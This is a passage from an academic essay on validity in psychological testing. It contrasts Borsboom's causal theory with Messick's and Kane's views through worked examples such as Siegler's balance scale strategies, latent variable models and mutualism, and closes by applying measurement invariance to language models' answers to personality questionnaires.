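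In a 1998 passage quoted by Hathcoat, Messick describes constructs as fallible attempts to capture traits that exist whether or not anyone has described them. He adds that some useful constructs have no counterpart in reality. Kane's approach, by contrast, takes no general position on whether attributes exist. Hathcoat thinks it can stay neutral because some uses of a test, such as prediction, don't depend on whether the attribute exists. On the causal theory, a test can never be valid for a construct that has no counterpart in reality, however useful the construct is.

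### The two theories compared

| | Causal theory | Unified validity |
|---|---|---|
| What is valid? | A test, for a particular attribute | An interpretation or use of scores |
| What is validity? | A fact about the test, known or unknown | A judgement of evidence and theory |
| Does it come in degrees? | No | Yes |
| Do social consequences count? | No, they are a separate question | Yes, as one aspect of the judgement |
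| Where does the response process come in? | It is how the attribute affects the scores | It is one source of evidence |

The disagreement over whether tests or interpretations are valid is smaller than it looks. Borsboom always specifies what a test is valid for, and "this test is valid for reading ability" means much the same as the interpretation "these scores measure reading ability". Hathcoat observes that a follower of Kane can adopt that interpretation and try to defend it. But a follower of Kane can also defend decisions and interpretations that mention no attribute, and neither could be valid under the causal theory.

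Messick's wording is inconsistent about whether validity is a property or a judgement. He calls it a judgement, but he also calls it "an evolving property" and says that it belongs to the meaning of the scores. A judgement can change when new evidence arrives, even if the scores and what produced them stay the same. Borsboom's complaint that people confuse validity with validation seems fair here, although Messick could have answered it by saying "judgement" throughout.

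The same ambiguity affects the question of whether validity comes in degrees. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, writes that validity is "a matter of degree, not all or none" and that new findings can strengthen or weaken it. If he means how well the evidence supports an interpretation, Borsboom has no reason to disagree, because he also thinks that validation can provide more or less support. He objects only to calling that support validity. The two theories do conflict over a test that only faintly reflects the intended attribute, because people who agree on the facts about the test can still disagree about what to call it.

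The response process matters more in the causal theory than in Messick's. On the causal theory, if a test is valid, there must be some process through which differences in the attribute lead to differences in the answers. A researcher who hasn't found that process may still be right that the test is valid, but she can't yet say how the attribute affects the answers. For Messick, validity is a judgement that partly concerns what she has found, so it can be favourable while the process remains unknown. But he sometimes comes closer to Borsboom. He calls it "a fundamental feature" of construct validity that researchers try to identify the mechanisms behind performance, usually by breaking a task into its component processes. This is hard to reconcile with his allowing researchers to leave those mechanisms out.

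### A reading test that rewards test-wiseness

Suppose an insurance company gives a reading test to applicants for claims handler jobs. Each question offers four answers, and the test writer tended to make the right one the longest. Some applicants have test-wiseness, which is skill at using such clues, and can choose correctly without reading the passage. Suppose also that the scores correlate .40 with supervisors' ratings a year later, because people who notice oddly worded answers also notice oddly worded claims.

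Under the causal theory, the test's validity for reading ability depends on whether reading ability makes any difference to the scores. In the linear model *X* = λ*A* + β*B* + *E*, *A* is now reading ability and *B* is test-wiseness, each again with a variance of 1. If every applicant reads well enough to follow the passages, further differences in reading ability may have no effect, so that λ is 0. In that case the test is invalid for reading ability among these applicants and valid for test-wiseness, even though the scores correlate with supervisors' ratings.

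Now let λ be 0.2 and β be 0.8. The test is then valid for reading ability. But the share of its non-random variation that comes from reading is

$$\frac{0.2^2}{0.2^2+0.8^2} \approx 0.06$$

or about 6%. Messick would see little difference between this test and the first, because irrelevant variance makes up nearly all the consistent variation in both. Most people who rely on a reading test would probably side with him. The causal theorist can report that only 6% of this variation comes from reading, but the word "valid" doesn't convey it.

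Messick could judge the use of the test for hiring differently. He allows that if a tester only wants to predict a performance that also requires the extra skill, the variation due to that skill is relevant to the prediction. The company could therefore be justified in hiring by these scores even if it had no grounds for saying that they show who reads well.

Messick would still want to know why the scores predict the ratings. If supervisors base their ratings partly on another multiple-choice exam where the right answers are the longest, the correlation may show only that the same people chose the longest answers on both tests. He would also consider whom the test disadvantages. A good reader whose school never taught exam technique might miss out on the job, and because this results from variance irrelevant to reading, he would count it against the test's validity.

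Kane's approach leads to a similar verdict in fewer steps. Hathcoat reports that Kane thinks we don't need a deep understanding of how people do a job to find out whether they can do it. The company needs to show that applicants would score about the same on another set of questions, that those with higher scores do better work, and that selecting them brings more benefit than harm. It doesn't need to mention reading ability. If the company then sends low scorers on a reading course, it is relying on a new inference, which fails.

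### Decisions and doubtful causes

Schools and employers use tests mainly to make decisions, and for many of these decisions, showing that a test is valid in the causal sense is neither necessary nor sufficient. An insurance company can know that differences in reading ability affect the scores and still not know whether to use the test. This objection came up in a 2017 exchange in the journal *Measurement*, where Andrew Maul had shown that the usual checks on a questionnaire could give good results even when he had deliberately made the items uninterpretable. He wanted researchers to define the attributes they measure better and to treat claims about measurement as hypotheses that could turn out false.

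Torres Irribarra (2017), in *Measuring Well What Is Ill Defined?*, agreed with Maul that psychologists should define attributes more carefully and stop validating questionnaires by routine. But he thought Maul treated validation too much as a scholarly pursuit. Schools also use the same statistics to justify using questionnaires to judge their performance, and a debate about whether attributes exist can draw attention away from what a questionnaire is for. He added that researchers who want to give up a single procedure for all cases must consider the intended use, because otherwise they have little basis for deciding what each case needs.

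Borsboom can accept nearly all of this and still deny that it concerns validity. On his view, whether the SAT, an American admissions test, helps a university choose its students is important but separate from validity. This reply is consistent, but it makes validity less useful to the people who most often ask about it. For example, an employer who hears that a test is valid will reasonably take that as a recommendation to use it.

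A better answer for the causal theorist is that decisions themselves often depend on causes. Suppose applicants start taking courses in spotting the longest answer. Their scores will rise, but they may be no better at noticing doubtful claims, and the correlation of .40 will probably fall. Or suppose an editor makes all the answers the same length. The test will become a better measure of reading but may become a worse guide to whom to hire. The company can foresee these results, rather than discover them after hiring people, only if it knows why its scores predict good work.

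Kane's side also objects that causal claims about psychological attributes are hard to establish. Hathcoat notes that Borsboom gives few details of how a researcher would establish them. Even if a latent variable model fits the answers well, a model with a different causal explanation may fit them equally well. In his contribution to the exchange, *Causal Interpretations of Psychological Attributes*, Kane (2017) resisted the proposal that researchers should formulate causal theories linking attributes to their measures, arguing that causal inference isn't straightforward.

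The reply to Kane in that exchange argued that he was repeating a mistake of behaviourism, the movement that tried to confine psychology to observable behaviour. Behaviourists had let the limits of what they could find out restrict the theories they were willing to state. The reply granted that causal inference is difficult, but argued that researchers can still test causal hypotheses by checking whether a suitable latent variable model fits the data and by interviewing people about how they reached their answers.

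This is a good answer to anyone who thinks researchers shouldn't propose causal theories of test scores. But competing models still limit how much a good fit can show, as Hathcoat pointed out, and interviews help little when people don't know how they reached an answer. The reply also doesn't show that a tester needs a causal theory before she can justify any decision. The insurance company has to hire somebody this year, and a well-checked prediction may be the best guide it has. If the company also claims that its test measures reading, though, it is making a causal claim on Borsboom's account of measurement, and we shouldn't accept that claim on weaker evidence just because it is hard to support.

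A researcher can accept a causal condition and still use imperfect tests. Eronen (2024), in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, starts from a minimal causal condition and argues that psychological measurement differs from physical measurement but can still be useful.

### Where they would do the same research

Researchers on both sides would want to run much the same studies on the company's test. They could give some applicants the questions without the passages. Guessing among four answers gives 25% right on average, so if these applicants got 60% right, they would have to be using clues or prior knowledge. The researchers could then write new questions in which the longest answer is wrong and see whose scores fall. They could also ask applicants to think aloud as they choose.

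Researchers could also run an experiment, assigning people at random to lessons in reading, lessons in examination technique or no lessons, and then comparing their scores. For the causal theorist, this comes close to the intervention that separates a cause from a correlation. Messick recommends experiments for his own reasons, and suggests, for example, checking that scores on a knowledge test rise after instruction in the subject. Both Messick and the causal theorist would also investigate whether equally good readers from different groups get different scores. Messick would call such a difference construct-irrelevant difficulty or easiness, and Borsboom would call it a failure of measurement invariance.

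Their plans differ once these studies are done. Messick and Kane would follow the people whom the company hired and, where possible, those it rejected, to learn whether the test had served its purpose and what unwanted effects it had. Borsboom would regard this as worthwhile research on a different question. If nobody could observe or experiment on how applicants chose their answers, Messick would accept a strong enough body of other evidence instead. Borsboom would treat that evidence as indirect support for a hypothesis about the response process, and would still want someone to find out how the applicants had chosen their answers.

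## What does it take to explain how a test-taker reaches an answer?

On the causal theory, researchers have to trace the response process, from when a child reads an item to when she writes an answer. Correlations can't reveal this process because they are calculated from final scores. Suppose an arithmetic test correlates .70 with school marks in mathematics. The correlation would be the same whether the children worked out each product or recalled it from a memorized times table, as long as each child's score stayed the same.

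### Construct representation and nomothetic span

In 1983 the psychologist Susan Embretson named two aspects of construct validity. Construct representation concerns the processes, strategies and knowledge that people use to solve test items. Nomothetic span concerns how test scores relate to other measures on which people differ. Most of the evidence Cronbach and Meehl discussed concerns nomothetic span. Studying construct representation calls for methods from the psychology laboratory. Yang and Embretson's *Construct Validity and Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment* lists experiments that alter the items, mathematical models of performance, and recordings of eye movements.

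Embretson expected nomothetic span to depend on construct representation, since the way people solve an item determines which of their abilities help them. *Cognitive Design Principles and the Successful Performer* (Embretson, 1996) compares two tests of spatial ability that use the same type of item, which shows an unfolded shape and asks which solid object it would make. In the older test, people can often rule out a wrong answer without mentally folding the shape, because some feature of the answer doesn't match the drawing. Embretson wrote the wrong answers in her own test to prevent this. Earlier models of difficulty and response times had suggested that people relied less on words to solve her items.

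She randomly assigned 209 undergraduates to start with one test or the other, gave each of them eight further tests of spatial and verbal ability, and analysed the results of 187. She used factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many tests by a few latent variables, and concluded that verbal abilities mattered substantially less in the new test.

The plain correlations hardly show this. Her measure of verbal coding, a task of translating symbols into language, correlated .41 with the older test and .44 with hers. For each of the eight further tests, the correlations with the two spatial tests differed by no more than .11. Her conclusion therefore depends on the factor model. But if the earlier evidence about difficulty and response times is right, people solve the two tests in different ways, and someone who saw only the correlations would have had little reason to suspect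 it.

### The balance scale test

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden used the balance scale test as a case where psychologists do have a theory of how people reach their answers. The task comes from Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget, who studied how children's thinking develops. A child sees a beam with evenly spaced pegs on either side of a central support. Equal weights sit on some of the pegs, and a pin holds the beam still. The child predicts whether the beam will tip left, tip right or stay level when someone removes the pin. The correct method is to multiply the number of weights on each side by their distance from the centre. The side with the larger product goes down.

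Robert Siegler, a developmental psychologist, proposed that children use one of four strategies, which become more complex with age:

- Rule I: the child counts the weights and ignores distance.
- Rule II: the child counts the weights, and looks at distance only if the numbers are equal.
- Rule III: the child considers both weight and distance, but guesses when they point to different sides.
- Rule IV: the child multiplies weight by distance and compares the products.

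Later researchers added a fifth strategy, in which the child adds weight and distance on each side and compares the sums.

To find out which strategy a child uses, a researcher needs conflict items, on which two candidate response processes give different answers. (Siegler used the term more narrowly, for items where one side has more weights and the other has them further out.) One example, the near item, has three weights at distance 1 on the left and two weights at distance 2 on the right. The products are 3 and 4, so the beam tips right. Another, the far item, has three weights at distance 3 on the left and two at distance 4 on the right. The products are 9 and 8, so the beam tips left.

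| Strategy | Near item | Far item |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only (Rule I) | Tips left: wrong | Tips left: correct |
| Counting, with distance for ties (Rule II) | Tips left: wrong | Tips left: correct |
| Guessing when weight and distance disagree (Rule III) | Correct one time in three | Correct one time in three |
| Adding | Stays level: wrong | Stays level: wrong |
| Multiplying (Rule IV) | Tips right: correct | Tips left: correct |

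On the far item, the counter, who ignores distance, always gets the answer right. A more advanced child, who knows that distance matters but not how to combine it with weight, gets it right only a third of the time. A teacher who used only such items would rank these two children in the wrong order and give the counter the same full marks as a child who multiplies. The near item separates the counter from both the multiplier and the adder, because each gives a different answer.

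One conflict item isn't enough to identify a child's strategy, since the child may slip or guess. A child who picks among the three answers at random has a 1 in 3 chance of giving the answer that a particular strategy predicts on one item, but a 1 in 243 chance of doing so on five out of five.

Conflict items can also only separate strategies that give different answers. Some children seem to solve these problems by imagining moving the larger pile outwards one peg at a time, removing a weight at each step, until the two sides match in number or in distance. Each step takes one from the weight and adds one to the distance, so their sum stays the same, and on Siegler's conflict items the child always gives the answer that adding weight and distance would give. To tell these two procedures apart, a researcher needs evidence besides the answers.

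### Finding the strategies in the answers

Siegler assigned each child to the strategy that best matched her answers, and allowed a certain number of mismatches. That number was arbitrary, and the method could only find strategies that he had already thought of. Later researchers therefore turned to latent class models, in which the latent variable is a category rather than a quantity. Here each category is a group of children who answer in the same way. Hofman, Visser and colleagues (2015), in *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited*, write the model as

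$$P(R=r)=\sum_{c} P(C=c)\prod_{i} P(R_i=r_i \mid C=c)$$

where *r* is a child's whole list of answers, *r<sub>i</sub>* is her answer to item *i*, and *c* is a class. The model multiplies the chances of her answers within each class, weights the result by the size of the class, and adds up over the classes.

Suppose half the children in a school count and half multiply. Each child gives the answer that fits her strategy 80% of the time, and each of the other two answers 10% of the time. A counter then says "left" to both the near and the far item with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a multiplier does so with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Under this model, the expected share of children who give this pair of answers is 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 36%. A child who gives it is a counter with probability 0.32/0.36, or about 89%.

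In practice, the researcher doesn't know the proportions or the probabilities. She estimates them from the answers, tries different numbers of classes and compares how well each model fits. She can then check whether the answers in each class match what Siegler's strategies predict.

In *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis* (1997), Brenda Jansen and Han van der Maas did this with the answers of 484 pupils in Grades 7 and 8. They found distinct strategies, some of which Siegler hadn't proposed. None of the pupils had acquired the correct rule, and the strategies of children in the transitional period were hard to identify. They also examined answers from a neural network that other psychologists had offered as a simulation of how children suddenly acquire rules. Latent class models didn't fit the network's answers, and they concluded that rules couldn't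 describe its behaviour.

In a larger study, *The Development of Children's Rule Use on the Balance Scale Task*, Jansen and van der Maas (2002) tested 805 people aged 5 to 19. They concluded that children use rules and that these differ with age, but that some children apply their rule consistently and others don't. In *Rule transition on the balance scale task*, Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser (2007) found that counters kept to their strategy throughout the test, as did children who added or used a similar shortcut. These shortcuts were among the most common strategies from age 11. Children who used distance only for ties sometimes switched to guessing. Those who seemed to guess on conflict items sometimes switched to other strategies, and Jansen and colleagues doubt that Rule III is a rule. Very few people in either study multiplied.

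The pattern of answers matters more than the total, because children who use different methods can get the same total. The 2002 study used five types of item. On a test with five items of each type, a child who only counts would average 10 out of 25, an adder 20 and a multiplier 25. A child who uses distance for ties and a child who guesses on the conflict items would both average 15. But the first would get all five conflict-weight items right, where the side with more weights goes down, and the guesser would get about a third of them.

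The causal theory requires differences in strategy to produce differences in the outcome of the test, but that outcome can be a pattern of answers, and a better strategy doesn't have to earn more points. Many of the usual latent variable models assume that the chance of a right answer rises with the attribute, so they would be the wrong models for this test. Borsboom observes that psychological theories tend to be verbal and almost narrative, so researchers have to fill gaps in them before testing them with a formal model. Siegler's rules leave much smaller gaps, because they predict a particular answer to nearly every item.

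The evidence for the strategies is still uneven. Hofman and colleagues reanalysed the answers of 779 people from the 2002 study and found nine classes, of which they could interpret six. The model assigned the counters to their class with an average probability of .95. The averages were .65 to .77 for the other five interpretable classes and .56 to .63 for the remaining three. Other psychologists defended Siegler's original scoring against latent class analysis. Van der Maas, Quinlan and Jansen replied in *Towards better computational models of the balance scale task* that his scoring amounts to a very restricted latent class model and so shares the problems of such models.

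### Rules or weighing up?

A rival theory holds that children don't follow separate rules but weigh up both dimensions at once, giving more importance to one or the other. Hofman and colleagues turned it into a model with the formula

$$\theta = \alpha\,\Delta w + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta d$$

where Δ*w* and Δ*d* are the differences between the two sides in weight and in distance, and α is the importance that the child gives to weight. Taking the differences as left minus right, the child says "left" if θ is far enough above zero, "right" if it is far enough below, and "level" otherwise.

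The near and far items both have Δ*w* = 1 and Δ*d* = −1, so θ is 2α − 1 for both. A child who weighs the dimensions in this way must give the same answer to both items, although the correct answers differ. Anyone who reliably gets both right is using another method, such as multiplying.

Hofman and colleagues compared the paper test with an online game in which 808 children had 20 seconds for each item, learned at once whether they were right, and won or lost points. The paper answers fitted distinct rules better than a mixture of rules and weighing up, while the game answers fitted the mixture better. Under the weighing model, 36% of the children who took the paper test responded only to the number of weights, compared with 4% in the game. Players also did better when the products of the two sides were further apart, as we would expect if they were judging roughly instead of applying a rule.

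The comparison doesn't prove that the time limit or the rewards changed how children think, because the players were generally younger and many had practised a lot. Hofman and colleagues still think the game's conditions best explain the difference, partly because experiments on how people learn categories have shown similar effects.

### Checking a proposed process

A sceptic could object that "she uses Rule I" summarizes a child's answers without explaining them. To meet the objection, researchers need evidence about the process that doesn't come from the answers alone.

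Researchers can ask the child how she reached her answer. Siegler interviewed children about their methods before he designed his items, and he reported that their explanations agreed with their answers. But Jansen and colleagues point out that a child may misunderstand the experimenter, or may reason better than she can explain. They cite a study in which Siegler and Elsbeth Stern found that children could discover a strategy without being aware of it, so a child who can't describe a strategy may still be using it. Adults who think aloud may also be unable to describe their strategies, and talking may change how they work.

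Response times don't depend on what people can put into words. Van der Maas and Jansen measured them on the balance scale in 2003 and found that they mostly matched the rules, but children using Rule II took longer than expected on items with unequal numbers of weights. According to Siegler, these children only need to compare the numbers, so they should answer quickly. They apparently pay some attention to distance as well, and Jansen and colleagues think the definition of the rule should change to reflect this. The response times therefore gave a reason to revise a theory that already fitted most of the answers. But a long pause can also come from doubt or a wandering mind, so response times are most useful when a theory predicts in advance which items will be slow.

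Researchers can also try to change the process. In an experiment with 420 children, Jansen and colleagues gave some of them feedback on their mistakes. Children using Rule I and Rule II both began to answer differently, but after two weeks the change had lasted only among those who had started with Rule I. This comes close to intervening on the attribute, but the researchers still had to infer the new strategies from the children's answers.

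A fourth method is to design items whose difficulty the theory predicts. In her spatial test, Embretson varied how much rotating and folding each item required. As a simple illustration, one could write the difficulty of item *i* as

$$d_i = c_0 + c_1 r_i + c_2 f_i$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the amount of rotation, *f<sub>i</sub>* is the number of surfaces to fold, and the researcher estimates the other three numbers from people's answers. If people do turn and fold the shape in their heads, then *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> should both be positive. If they only look for mismatched features, extra folding should make little difference. With enough knowledge of this kind, a computer can write new items of a chosen difficulty while the person is taking the test, as Embretson, in *Measuring Human Intelligence with Artificial Intelligence*, proposes.

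A successful model of difficulty explains why some items are harder than others, but the causal theory also requires an explanation of why some people score higher than others. Perhaps everyone has to fold the shape mentally and nearly everyone can, but scores differ because some people check their work more carefully. To rule this out, the researcher has to compare people, so she also needs evidence about nomothetic span.

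### Questionnaires about personality

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden contrasted the balance scale with questionnaires about extraversion, where they saw no account of how the trait produces the answers. A typical item asks people how much they agree that they enjoy parties. Survey researchers commonly divide the process of answering into understanding the question, recalling relevant occasions, forming a judgement and choosing a response. This account is plausible, but it applies to any question people answer about themselves and doesn't include extraversion.

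Extraversion could have its effect earlier, by leading people to go to more parties and enjoy them more, so that they have more pleasant evenings to remember. Psychologists have since developed theories that might supply this part of the explanation. For example, whole trait theory, which William Fleeson and Eranda Jayawickreme proposed in 2015, explains extraverted behaviour partly by people's goals and how they interpret situations. But a theory of how people behave at parties doesn't by itself explain how they fill in questionnaires. Someone might tick "strongly agree" because she remembers enjoying parties, because she thinks of herself as a sociable person, or because she is applying for a job in sales. With a theory comparable to Siegler's, researchers could identify which of these processes a given person uses, and write items on which the processes lead to different answers.

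Alternatively, "extraversion" may just be a name for a collection of tendencies that includes enjoying parties. In that case the trait doesn't cause the enjoyment, any more than socioeconomic status causes a person's salary, and researchers who study response processes won't find a causal link from the trait to the answer.

### Building validity in

The 2004 article also claims that test makers must largely build validity into a test as they construct it, and can't expect to establish it afterwards with statistics. Yang and Embretson make a related complaint that test makers ordinarily rely on an item writer's skill and on expert opinion, then check the finished items with techniques such as factor analysis.

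The balance scale gives a good reason to agree. If a test contained only items like the far item, counters and multipliers would both get full marks, and no analysis of their answers could tell them apart. Someone had to think of both strategies and write items on which they lead to different answers. For the same reason, Embretson had to know that people could solve folding problems by matching features before she could write answer choices that prevented it.

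Taken literally, though, the claim doesn't follow from the causal definition, under which validity doesn't depend on how the test was made. A teacher who picks twenty sums without any theory may still produce a valid test. Careful design only makes that result more likely and easier to explain.

Designers also make mistakes that only later evidence reveals. Siegler designed his items around four strategies, which did not include adding. A child who adds can look like a child who multiplies unless the test includes items on which the sums and the products give different answers. Other researchers noticed the adding strategy by studying how children answered, and then sorted the conflict items into those that adding solves and those that it doesn't. Children playing the online game seem to have answered the same types of item in another way, so a test maker who wants to build validity in has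 to specify how people will take the test as well as what is in it. If a school turns the paper version into a timed contest with prizes, it needs to find out again which strategies its pupils are using.

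## What has to exist, and between whom must it vary?

In the balance scale test the attribute is a strategy, and few people would deny that children have strategies. It is harder to say what must exist for a test to measure intelligence, extraversion or a language model's reasoning ability. Borsboom argues that nobody can measure what isn't there, but his argument doesn't help us decide which attributes are there.

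### Causes and summaries

Statisticians can connect a latent variable to a set of answers in two directions. In a reflective model, the attribute causes the answers. The simplest version gives the score on item *i* as

$$x_i = \nu_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

where ξ is the attribute, ν<sub>i</sub> is a constant, ε<sub>i</sub> is error, and λ<sub>i</sub>, the loading, is the strength of the attribute's effect on the item. In a formative model, the indicators make up the variable:

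$$\eta = \tau + \sum_i \gamma_i\,y_i + \delta$$

Here η is the variable, the *y<sub>i</sub>* are the indicators, the γ<sub>i</sub> are their weights, τ is a constant, and δ is the part of η that the indicators don't account for.

*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) illustrates the reflective model with dominance. Dominant people are more likely than submissive people to agree that they would make a good military leader, because their dominance causes the answer. In Borsboom's example of an index, socioeconomic status, causation runs the other way, from salary to status.

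A formative variable can still be useful. A researcher may choose the weights so that status predicts health as well as possible, and check whether the single figure predicts health as well as income, education and neighbourhood do separately. But good prediction wouldn't show that status exists apart from these three things. Since status has no effect on them, the causal theory doesn't count the figure as a measurement.

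A sociologist might object that standing in a community is real, and that people of high standing get better-paid jobs. Borsboom and colleagues allow that if something real causes the indicators, that part of the model is reflective, and the researcher has to defend it as a causal hypothesis. They also admit that it is often unclear which model applies, as with mental disorders and their diagnostic criteria. Depression may cause low mood, poor sleep and tiredness, or "depression" may be a name for having enough of these symptoms at once.

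### What a good fit can't show

Psychologists mostly use reflective models, and Borsboom and colleagues argue that this commits them to the reality of the attribute. If a tester estimates that John is more intelligent than Jane, the theory behind the estimate lets the tester calculate the probability that this order is wrong, and it can be wrong only if there is a right order. Adaptive tests raise a different problem for the view that intelligence is nothing more than the total score, because they give different items to different people and then place everyone on one scale. If each set of items defined its own variable, there would be no common scale.

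They concede that this makes realism the natural reading of the models, but perhaps not the only one. The argument also concerns only what the tester assumes, and her assumption may be false even if her model fits. They cite a 1978 demonstration by Wood in which people tossed coins and each toss counted as the answer to an item. The results fit the Rasch model, a standard latent variable model for tests, perfectly, although nobody supposes that an ability for tossing coins produced them. A good fit also doesn't show what kind of thing a latent variable is. A model with five continuous traits and a model with six distinct types of person fit the correlations among personality items equally well.

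### Abilities that help one another

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the usual explanation is that general intelligence is a common cause of all the scores. In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, mutualism, in which a child's abilities help one another grow. For example, a child with a large vocabulary follows her arithmetic lessons more easily, and practice in arithmetic may help her follow an argument in a book.

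For two abilities, the simplest version of the model has the levels settle where

$$x_1 = k_1 + m\,x_2, \qquad x_2 = k_2 + m\,x_1$$

with *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub> as the levels that each ability would reach alone, and *m*, between 0 and 1, as the help it gets from the other. Solving the equations gives

$$x_1 = \frac{k_1 + m\,k_2}{1-m^2}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{k_2 + m\,k_1}{1-m^2}$$

Suppose that *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub> are unrelated across children and vary equally. The correlation between the two abilities is then 2*m*/(1 + *m*²), or about .38 when *m* is 0.2, even though they have no common cause. If many such abilities all help one another equally, every correlation is the same, and a reflective model with a single latent variable fits them exactly.

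Network accounts apply the same idea to symptoms and attitudes. Poor sleep makes a person tired, so she falls behind at work, and worry about work keeps her awake. Symptoms like these would cluster in some people even if no underlying illness caused them all.

If an account of this kind is true of intelligence, a vocabulary test may still be valid for vocabulary and an arithmetic test for arithmetic. But no test would be valid for general intelligence in the causal sense, because the term would refer to a pattern among abilities or to a summary of them. This is consistent with the causal theory, and would mean that many tests measure something narrower than their names suggest.

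Correlations collected on one occasion can't distinguish the two explanations, but an experiment might. If a reading programme enlarged some children's vocabulary, mutualism predicts that their arithmetic would later improve a little. If only a common cause links the two abilities, their arithmetic should not change.

Borsboom himself has moved towards a network view of attributes. Ramminger and Jacobs connect his recent description of attributes as "organizing principles" with network psychometrics, and describe the 2004 theory as designed for latent variable analysis, which psychologists still use widely. His renewed interest in content validity fits this change. If depression causes all its symptoms, a questionnaire that omits sleep loses some precision but still measures depression. If depression consists of the symptoms and their effects on one another, the same questionnaire leaves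 out part of it. That would bring Borsboom closer to Messick, who thought that a test could be less valid because it was too narrow. The change doesn't by itself count against the 2004 definition, since one can keep it and think that fewer psychological attributes satisfy it.

### Defining the attribute instead

In *Clarifying the concept of validity*, Borgstede, Buntins and Eggert reject the existence condition. They hold that an attribute must be well defined before anyone can ask whether a test measures it, but that it doesn't have to exist. They also argue that once the attribute is well defined, no further questions remain.

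They consider two theories of measurement. For an operationalist, intelligence is whatever number the testing procedure produces, so every test is valid by definition. On the representational theory, another name for fundamental measurement theory, the numbers preserve observed relations, such as which of two stones pushes down its side of a balance. Together, the observed relation and a model that fits it define the attribute. The test measures that attribute if the model fits and measures nothing if it doesn't. Neither theory allows a test to measure something other than what it should.

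Borgstede and colleagues conclude that people who ask whether an intelligence test really measures intelligence are comparing a technical term with an everyday word. They liken this to expecting the physicist's "work" to apply to work-life balance. They think the concept of validity mainly serves to justify selecting people by their scores, and that psychologists should model their tests on scientific theories and stop trying to match common sense.

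Wood's coins are a problem for this position, because the Rasch model fits the tosses, yet the tosses don't seem to measure anything. A defender could answer that the model would assign all the tossers the same ability, so the "test" at least finds no differences between them. The balance raises a more serious problem. If some of the stones are magnetic and someone has hidden magnets under both pans, the balance may still rank the stones consistently, but it will rank the magnetic ones too high. A physicist would say that it gives the wrong weights, and she would be relying on other effects of weight, such as how far each stone stretches a spring, rather than on everyday language.

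Borgstede and colleagues could reply that a full physical theory defines weight by all these relations together. But then we would again have to investigate whether this particular balance measures weight. The same would be true of an intelligence test if psychologists ever have a theory that connects intelligence with more than the answers to one set of items.

The demand for definitions is easier to accept. Ramminger and Jacobs observe that realists and their critics agree that we need a substantive theory of what a test is meant to measure. This matters for language models too. Freiesleben also doubts their capabilities, and nobody can find out whether a model has "reasoning ability" without first deciding what would count as having it.

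### Differences between people and processes within one person

The causal condition concerns variation in an attribute, not just its existence. Most psychological data record how people differ from one another at a single point in time. Borsboom and colleagues argue that such data can support claims about why people differ, but not about what happens inside any one person.

A pattern across people can differ from the pattern within each person. In a classroom, children who spend longer on each sum may get fewer right than their classmates, because weaker pupils work slowly. Yet each child may get more right when she takes longer. A teacher who assumed that the pattern across the class held for each child would wrongly conclude that they should all work faster.

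Latent variable models leave the same gap. Suppose that people at John's level of intelligence have a .70 probability of answering an item correctly. This could mean that John would get it right on 70% of occasions, or that 70% of the people at his level would always get it right and the other 30% never would. If each person answers only once, the data look the same either way. To find out which is true of John, a psychologist would have to ask him the same question many times and wipe his memory after each answer.

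Borsboom and colleagues imagine Albert Einstein taking an intelligence test that asks him to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the two before it, and writes 13. Intelligence isn't one of these steps. It may explain why Einstein scores higher than another test taker, John, but they argue that the statement "if Einstein had been less intelligent, he would have scored lower" really compares Einstein with someone else. With height, the comparison between people also describes a change Einstein could undergo, because platform shoes would help him reach a high shelf just as being taller would.

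Equally intelligent people may answer the same item through different processes. John may fail it because he can't remember a series of patterns, while Peter fails it because he can't imagine a shape rotating. So if we explain Einstein's answer by "his intelligence", and mean by this whatever process led him to it, we are saying only that some process produced the answer.

Molenaar and colleagues simulated people who each had their own latent structure, so that one person's answers over time depended on one latent variable and another's on two or more. When they analysed everyone's answers from a single occasion, a model with one or two latent variables fitted very well, even if most of the individuals had some other structure.

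According to Borsboom and colleagues, some attributes may explain both differences between people and changes within a person. Arousal can explain both if a person differs from her calmer self in the same way that she differs from a calmer person. Psychological distress might vary along one dimension in some people and along several in others. A perfectly stable trait would explain differences between people but no changes within a person. Borsboom and colleagues found it slightly embarrassing that psychologists couldn't say which of these descriptions fitted intelligence, personality traits or attitudes.

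Their argument is less troubling for attributes that change. A child's arithmetic ability grows as she learns, and a teacher can test her before and after a term's lessons. The problem also does not arise for strategies on the balance scale, because "she only counts the weights" describes both what one child does and how she differs from a child who multiplies. When the attribute is a way of reaching answers, evidence about it can support claims both about individuals and about the differences between them.

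### From people to language models

A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their benchmark scores. It compares models with one another, but the claim that a model solves problems by reasoning is about that model alone. If every model on a leaderboard could add equally well, addition would explain none of the differences in rank, even though no model could solve the mathematics problems without it.

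Language models do have one advantage as test-takers. A researcher can ask a model the same question a hundred times, each time in a new conversation with no record of the earlier ones, whereas with John we had to imagine wiping his memory.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers shouldn't infer human traits from a language model's scores on human tests. They adopt the 2004 definition of validity, and also ask for measurement invariance before anyone compares models with people. They write the condition as

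$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

where *F* is the distribution of scores, *y* is a level of the attribute and *g* is a group. In the reflective equation above, this requires each item to have the same loading, constant and distribution of errors for language models as for people.

One personality item, for example, asks whether the respondent "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Its designers intended it to reflect open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was .60, and none of its loadings on the other four traits exceeded .22. Sühr and colleagues gave the whole questionnaire 100 times to a 2023 version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4, with a setting that lets the answers vary at random. The item's loading on open-mindedness was .25, and none of its five loadings reached the .30 that they required. Squaring the loadings shows that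 open-mindedness accounted for 36% of the variation in people's answers to the item and about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's.

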